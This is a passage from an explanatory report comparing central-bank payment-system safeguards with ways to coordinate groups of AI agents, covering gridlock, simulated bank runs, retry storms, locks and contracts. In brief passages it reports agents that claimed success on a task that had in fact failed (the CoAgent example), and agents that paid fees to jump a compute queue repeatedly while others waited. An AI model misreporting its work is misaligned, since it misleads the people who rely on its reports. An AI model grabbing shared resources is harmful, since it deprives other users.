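AgentBank could also suffer a run, because it invests money that depositors can withdraw at any time. If it loses 5% of its assets and keeps paying withdrawals in full, the depositors who wait bear the whole loss. Once AgentBank has paid out half of the deposits, the remaining depositors can recover only 90% of their money, and once it has paid out nine-tenths, only 50%. Each depositor therefore has a reason to withdraw before the others.

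Xiang and colleagues simulated how quickly depositors could empty a reserve. They assumed that automated depositors typically react to bad news in one minute and human ones in six hours. The automated depositors emptied the reserve in 27 seconds, while the humans took 2.6 hours. An operator that had to hold a meeting before suspending withdrawals would act far too late to stop the automated depositors.

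Their proposed remedy is an automatic rule. As soon as the bank records a 5% loss, it pays every withdrawal at 95%, so nobody gains by withdrawing first. But when the bank recorded the loss 30 minutes late, automated depositors could withdraw in full before the rule took effect, and human owners recovered only 90.2%.

The depositors in that simulation followed formulas, but in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, decided whether each depositor would withdraw. Its simulation had three banks with 50 depositors each. Two represented Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic, American banks that failed in 2023, and the third represented a safer regional bank. In each round, depositors saw their bank's finances, the previous round's withdrawals and other depositors' social media posts.

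Silicon Valley Bank failed after depositors withdrew 30% of their money, and First Republic failed at 40%. The regional bank lost 6% and survived. These totals average about 25%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's separate finding that even insured depositors withdrew at a rate of 35%. A limit on how much each bank could pay out per round may account for part of the difference, but the paper does not explain it.

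The paper also reports a tipping point at which First Republic went from usually surviving to usually failing, as bad news about one bank spread more easily to customers of the next. But at the settings that best matched real social media data, First Republic failed in 13 of 20 runs even when no news spread this way, and in 17 of 20 when it did. This difference does not suggest a sharp threshold.

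These results are little evidence of how AI agents would manage their users' money. The language model played the role of human depositors, and its instructions stated that depositors are more likely to withdraw when their neighbours are worried. The researchers also scripted parts of the crisis, including the early decline of Silicon Valley Bank. Replacing the language model with a simple formula produced much the same pattern, so the outcome depended mostly on how the simulation connected the depositors.

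### What officials have warned of and proposed

Official warnings about payment jams caused by AI agents are still forecasts. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note, describes adoption as early and limited and reports no payment jam caused by AI agents. The April 2026 freeze began with an attack on a cryptocurrency service.

Their main proposal is to separate an agent's decision from the payment itself. They divide a payment into three layers:

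- In the intent layer, the agent interprets what its user wants, compares options and proposes a payment.
- In the control layer, fixed rules check the proposal against the user's mandate, spending limits and legal requirements such as sanctions.
- In the settlement layer, an RTGS system or another payment network carries out the approved instruction without changing it.

This separation exists because a language model can respond differently to identical requests, and a final payment is difficult or impossible to reverse. If an agent misreads its instructions, the control layer can stop it from paying the wrong person or spending too much.

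A control layer of fixed rules can reject a payment that an agent proposes, but it offers less protection against gridlock because it has nothing to check when the agent decides to wait. In Aldasoro and Desai's first scenario, the two delayed payments would never have reached the control layer. To prevent such delays, the rules would also have to require agents to pay by a certain time.

Davidovic and Tourpe expect problems that checks on single payments would miss. If many agents use similar models, they may send payments at the same time, which could raise the demand for liquidity during the day and congest payment systems. They cite Alexandrova Kabadjova and colleagues for this, but that study looked at banks, not AI agents, and found that banks whose payments coincided more closely needed less liquidity. Synchronised payments are therefore a danger mainly when they all go in the same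 direction.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from the major economies, has focused on how individual firms use AI. In June 2026 the FSB (2026) proposed 12 "sound practices" for governing AI and for each stage from its development to its use. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reported that the FSB had warned that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify risks to the financial system. The FSB asked for comments by 22 July and planned a final report for October, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

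Each bank's internal checks can catch a faulty agent. But the agents could all pass these checks and still hold back payments at the same time, because holding back is often prudent for an individual bank.

Davidovic and Tourpe also recommend human approval for large or risky payments. But they note that waiting for approval could delay payments and increase liquidity risk, citing a summary of roundtables that the Bank of England published in February 2026. An approval rule based on size would slow the payments that other banks depend on most.

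Their last safeguard is a "kill switch" that can interrupt an agent. They recommend gradual restrictions instead of an abrupt shutdown, partly because one activation could set off others. Past payment outages suggest another risk. If a bank switches off the agent that sends its payments, it could become a liquidity sink, as the Bank of New York did during its 2001 outage.

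## Which central designs carry over from banks to AI agents?

AI agents can get stuck as a group even when none is faulty, and the remedy depends partly on whether they share a goal. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish failures to cooperate among agents with the same goal (miscoordination) from those among agents with different goals (conflict). They expect miscoordination to ease as models improve, but warn that greater ability could make conflict worse. The philosophers who blocked one another had a common goal, so a rule about which fork to take first was enough. Banks that wait for each other's money have different goals, as do AI depositors that withdraw early, so they need both a rule and a reason to follow it.

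The table lists seven designs from the earlier sections and what each relies on among banks.

| Design | Failure it cures | Why it works among banks |
|---|---|---|
| Joint settlement | Gridlock | Money is interchangeable, and the central bank can book many payments at the same instant |
| Central queue | Offsetting payments that sit unseen in separate queues | Banks have to submit their payments, or save liquidity by doing so |
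| Fixed order | Disputes over which payment goes first and, among agents, circular waits | Each bank ranks its own payments, and the operator follows the ranking |
| Early commitments | Waiting for others to go first, and runs | The operator sees every payment and can check whether a bank has sent its share |
| Emergency liquidity | Deadlock | The central bank can create money |
| Limits and halts | Liquidity sinks and runs | Each bank knows which bank it is paying |
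| Different assignments | Crowding | Banks seldom need this, because their customers and payments already differ |

### Three agents with compute credits

Joint settlement carries over exactly if agents owe one another something that works like money. Suppose agents A, B and C share a platform that charges for computing time in credits, and each holds 10 credits. For work already done, A owes B 15 credits, B owes C 20, and C owes A 25. None of them can pay first. If the platform books all three transfers at once, A ends with 20 credits (10 − 15 + 25), B with 5 (10 − 20 + 15) and C with 5 (10 − 25 + 20). The figures match the three-bank example, and the Danish algorithm would find the same solution because it uses only balances, amounts and the order of payments.

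Nobody appears to have published a test of this with language-model agents. A test is needed to learn how the agents would behave, though not to check the arithmetic. They might keep some debts out of the platform's records. They might also hold fewer credits once they learned that the platform would clear the queue anyway, as Canadian banks did in Lynx.

Some agent software already keeps accounts of this kind. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that reserves the most an action could use before the action starts, then charges for what the action used. Reservations prevent overspending, but they tie up credits. If five agents share 100 credits and each reserves 30 for a task that will use 10, only three can start, although all five tasks together would use 50.

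### The same circle without money

Now suppose A owes B a dataset, B owes C a code review, and C owes A the exclusive right to edit a file (a lock). The platform can no longer calculate a balance, because credits, datasets, reviews and locks have no common unit. It therefore can't determine which agent is short or by how much, or offset part of one obligation against part of another.

If the dataset and the review are finished and C no longer needs the lock, the platform can still collect all three and hand them over together, so that no agent has to go first and trust the others to follow. This is joint settlement by matching items instead of adding up amounts.

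More often, agents wait for work that nobody has done yet. For example, A may have to edit the file to build the dataset, B may need the dataset to test C's code, and C may not release the file until B has reviewed that code. Neither the dataset nor the review exists, so the platform has nothing to swap and has to break the circle instead. C could save its unfinished edit and release the file so that A can build the dataset and B can write the review. C could then take the file back.

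The platform can easily find such a circle by following each agent to the one it is waiting for until an agent appears twice. Choosing where to break it is harder, because someone has to judge whether C's half-finished edit can safely wait. Agents can also disagree about whether a review is complete. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists incompatible plans, outdated memories and different readings of the user's goal among the conflicts that ordinary file-merging tools do not detect.

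### A queue that sees every request

A central queue can match only the requests that reach it. The Bank of England bars CHAPS members from keeping their own queues for this reason, but agent software often has no equivalent rule. According to *S-Bus* (2026), three common frameworks for building groups of agents have no rules on which agent may change shared text, so one can silently overwrite another's work. S-Bus uses each agent's web traffic to infer what the agent has read, but *CoAgent* reports that in one coding test 74% of reads did not appear in that traffic. The CoAgent system lets agents act on shared files and systems only through registered tools, which record what each action reads and changes.

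The queue also has to detect duplicate requests. If a busy service is slow to answer, an agent's software usually times out and resends the request. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, tested the effect of this on a language model server. Requests arrived at 60% of the server's capacity, rose to 270% for just under two minutes, and fell back to 60% for twelve minutes. The software timed out after two minutes and retried up to three times. If every request were attempted four times, even the 60% load after the surge would become 240% of capacity.

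| Arrangement | Did service recover? | What happened to requests |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | Yes | Some from the surge failed |
| Retries, with no control | No | None sent after the surge got an answer |
| Retries, with the server cancelling abandoned work | No | 12–38% of those sent after the surge got an answer |
| Retries limited to 10% of first attempts | Yes | Many from the surge never got an answer |
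| Retries joined to the original request | Yes | All from the surge onward got an answer, some of them late |

Cancelling abandoned work never restored service. Each retry went to the back of a queue about two minutes long, so the server typically started on it less than half a second before the sender gave up again. In detailed traces of one model, the server spent 79–85% of its prompt processing on work it later cancelled.

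Joining retries to the original request worked because the server did each job only once. It failed if the server had already cancelled the original, but waiting ten seconds before cancelling gave the retry time to arrive. Delayed cancellation is better for agents that cannot finish a task without an answer. With a limit on retries, the server answered more of the later requests on time than it did with delayed cancellation. That may matter more if users can tolerate losing some of the earlier ones.

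This is the most direct evidence for central control of a queue of AI requests, although the requests were artificial and no agents made decisions in the test. Repeated requests can waste computing time, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that retrying an action with outside effects can also carry it out twice. An agent that retries a payment could therefore pay twice, as CHAPS members may have done when they sent payments again after the 2014 outage.

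### A fixed order of access

A fixed order determines which of a bank's own payments goes first. Among agents, it can also prevent circular waits, as it did for the philosophers. In a more realistic test in CoAgent, one agent had to repair three services running a faulty version of their software, while another had to set up a trial copy of one of them. The first agent listed the faulty services before the copy existed, and the second copied the faulty version before the repair. Both reported success, but the copy still had the fault.

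Running the two agents one after the other avoids this but is slow. The table compares it with four ways of running them together. The last column covers ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict.

| Method | Time for this pair | Correct result? | Average speed (one agent at a time = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 50.2 seconds | Yes | 1 |
| No coordination | 31.8 seconds | No | about 1.5 |
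| Locks | 53.1 seconds | Yes | 1.04 |
| Restart an agent after a conflict | 63.7 seconds | Yes | 0.93 |
| CoAgent's fixed order | 32.8 seconds | Yes | 1.4 |

Locks performed badly because agents read widely before they change anything. Each agent locked what it had read, then needed to change something the other had locked. This produced an average of 0.81 circular waits per trial. To end one, the system had to undo one agent's work. Databases have the same problem, but they usually hold locks for milliseconds, whereas an agent may hold them for minutes while it thinks.

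CoAgent ranks the agents before they start. If a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked one has already read, the system notifies the lower-ranked agent, which corrects only the affected part of its work. In the example, the second agent learned of the repair and changed one setting.

Notifications alone would not be enough. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 8, and one agent has to set *x* to half of *y* and the other *y* to half of *x*. If both act at once, *x* and *y* become 4. Each agent then learns that the number it used has changed and halves again, and this repeats forever. If the first agent has priority, it sets *x* to 4 and stops, and the second then sets *y* to 2 and stops.

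The method depends on being able to undo actions that turn out to be in the wrong order. Payments and emails cannot be undone, so CoAgent holds them until every higher-ranked agent has finished. A group of agents that mostly make payments would therefore gain little speed from the method.

CoAgent's test had only two agents at a time, and in 5 of 100 trials an agent misjudged whether a notification mattered. Neither agent had a reason to dispute its rank, but agents with different owners might compete for a higher rank. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents could pay a fee to move up a queue for cheap computing time, and some used the fee to take the cheap time repeatedly while others waited.

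Locks have also caused trouble in practice. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, first let agents of equal rank coordinate through a shared file. The agents held locks for too long, forgot to release them, and tried to lock or unlock when the rules did not allow it. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, twenty agents did only as much work as two or three. Setting the order of dependent tasks in advance looks more promising. *Position* cites a coding system that solved 22% of its problems with such a plan and 10% without it.

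### Contracts and mediators

A fixed order does not stop an agent from waiting if it gains by waiting. In the two-bank game with collateralised credit, each bank bore a cost of 3 if both paid early and 4 if both waited. If only one paid early, it bore 6 and the other bore 1. Commitments can stop an agent from waiting, as in FRAIL's bank runs, and a contract that makes waiting expensive is another option.

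Suppose the banks agree that a bank that waits must give 2.5 to a bank that pays early. If B pays early, paying early now costs A 3 and waiting costs it 3.5. If B waits, paying early costs A 3.5 and waiting costs it 4. Each bank therefore does better by paying early, whatever the other does. Any compensation above 2, the amount a bank would otherwise save by waiting, has this effect.

The banks could instead let a mediator choose for them. The mediator announces that it will send both banks' payments early if both sign up, but if only one does, it will send that bank's payment late. Signing up never leaves a bank worse off than waiting, and each saves 1 if both sign up. A central queue that releases a payment only when an offsetting one arrives works much the same way.

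*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both ideas with six language models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Each model was instructed to maximise its own points. The agents proposed the contracts and the mediator's rules, then voted on which to use. Scores run from 0, the result if no agent cooperates, to 1, the result if they all do. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models score best.

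| Arrangement | Average score | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Changing partners, with a long record of past play | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Changing partners, with a short record of past play | 0.32 | not calculated |
| The same partners every round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Banks deal with the same partners every day, but agents on an open network may rarely meet the same partner twice. In CoopEval, records of past play were a poor substitute for familiar partners. Agents cooperated less when the record also covered the past play of each partner's own partners. Agents also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

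Mediators did worse than contracts mainly because the two weakest models often failed to use them. Contracts also did not solve the problem for these two models in a stag hunt, the game that banks face when intraday credit carries a fee. Tewolde and colleagues prove that every arrangement they added can support cooperation, although their result for the short record is weaker. They also note that universal refusal to cooperate remains an equilibrium.

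CoopEval and FRAIL also enforced every promise automatically. A platform could do that for credits it holds, but it cannot make an agent deliver a good review. No test here shows what happens when an agent can break a promise.

### Spare capacity

A central bank can end a deadlock by creating money, but the operator of a computing platform would have to find more processors, perhaps by renting them. Handling repeated requests with extra capacity is also expensive. If agents may try each request four times, normal demand has to stay below 25% of capacity to leave room for every attempt. With a limit on retries, Zhang and Wang's server recovered with normal demand at 60% of capacity. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends reserving some capacity for recovery and admitting the backlog gradually. Doing so could have helped the Reserve Bank of Australia in January 2026, when a backlog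 slowed its file system.

Files are easier to supply than money in one respect, because an operator can copy them for free and let each agent work on its own copy without waiting for a lock. *Position* cites a coding test in which agents with separate copies scored 63.3%, compared with 55.5% for agents sharing one copy and 57.2% for a single agent. But copying only postpones conflicts until someone merges the results, and it does not work for a live database or a bank account. Researchers have yet to test how large a reserve a group of agents needs, or whether agents come to rely on it as banks have on large reserves.

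### Limits and halts

Limits keep agents from taking too much of a shared resource. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a program that sits between a group of agents and the AI service they share. The program tracks how many more requests the service will accept and pauses agents when few remain. It also adjusts how many requests run at once based on how quickly the service replies.

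*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a limit has to apply to whatever is scarce. A cap on the number of agents does little if the bottleneck is the time people need to review the agents' work. Limits should also apply to each owner instead of each agent. Banks can't multiply to get around a limit, but a user allowed ten requests per agent could get more by starting another agent.

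An agent that stops while it holds a lock can block other agents, much as a liquidity sink blocks other banks. ZenML reports that some of Cursor's agents failed while holding locks. An operator that halts an agent therefore needs to release the agent's locks and save or undo its unfinished work. This has not yet been tested with many agents and different owners.

### Different assignments for identical agents

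Giving agents different roles or numbers has the most direct experimental support as a remedy for crowding. In the test by Ezaki and colleagues, agents completed more jobs with two models when given different random numbers, even without being told how to use them. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested task assignment on coding work with up to five agents. The median speedup was 1.36 for teams whose tasks were assigned in advance and 0.88, a slowdown, for teams that divided up the work themselves.

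The assignments have to be compatible. Hammond and colleagues trained one model to follow the American convention of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and another to pull over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, even though each followed its own rule correctly, while two untrained models failed in only 2. Agents from different companies therefore need a common rule, and simply making them different could do harm.

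### Where the comparison breaks

Much of what central banks do depends on the law. A bank's debt is an exact sum, and a court can make the bank pay it. An agent's promise to do a review may be vague, and its owner and developer may disagree about who is responsible if the agent fails. Hammond and colleagues list liability for harm among the open problems in governing groups of agents.

Payment system operators also know and supervise their members. CHAPS had few direct members and required them to report technical problems promptly. Agents can be anonymous and far more numerous, and they can act within seconds, as automated depositors did in the simulated run on AgentBank. Rules that rely on notices, meetings or a bank's reputation would be too slow or too easy to evade, so agents need rules that software enforces automatically.

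Copies of one model may all run short at the same time, so a shared reserve protects them less. A limit that is safe for one agent may also be unsafe when a thousand copies each have it.

Agents are easier to manage than banks in some ways. An operator can often undo an agent's work or test copies of the agent before using it, neither of which is possible with a bank. If one firm owns all the agents, it can also assign their tasks and does not have to pay them to cooperate. Banks are therefore a closer comparison for agents with different owners than for a single firm's team of coding agents.

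### The case for letting agents coordinate themselves

A central operator can be slow or mistaken, and the payment outages showed the risk of everyone depending on one system. *DynaHMRC* (2026) found that robots planning for themselves generally did better than robots under a central planner. In one case, the planner misjudged how much of the task was complete and left every robot idle. Huang and colleagues also describe central agents that passed on unclear instructions without asking for clarification.

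*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) argues more broadly for self-organisation. Agents in groups of 4 to 256 invented their own roles and sometimes chose not to take part. Larger groups showed no statistically significant loss of quality, although that does not prove there was none.

One reply is that self-organisation still needs rules. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* concludes that self-organisation requires both a capable model and the right protocol. The robots in DynaHMRC still coordinated as a team from time to time. Cursor's agents failed when they had equal roles and a shared file. Cursor later reported that hundreds of agents had worked on one project for weeks under a system that included planning agents.

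A central reviewer can also catch mistakes. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites measurements in which errors grew by a factor of 17.2 among independent agents and 4.4 under central coordination. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) also describes decentralised groups whose members debate one another's answers. These groups may catch some errors without a central reviewer.

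How much agents should decide for themselves probably depends on the task. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) varied this freedom and found that no single setting was best across all kinds of work.

Most of these objections concern a central planner, which tells each agent what to do. A central bank has a narrower role. It keeps the accounts, settles payments and enforces a few rules, while banks decide whom to pay. CoAgent divides the work similarly. Its software tracks changes and keeps the order, while each agent decides how to correct its own work. Such an operator needs to know much less than a planner, so it can be wrong about fewer things. It can still break down, and agents then need a safe rule to follow without it, such as letting locks expire after a set time.
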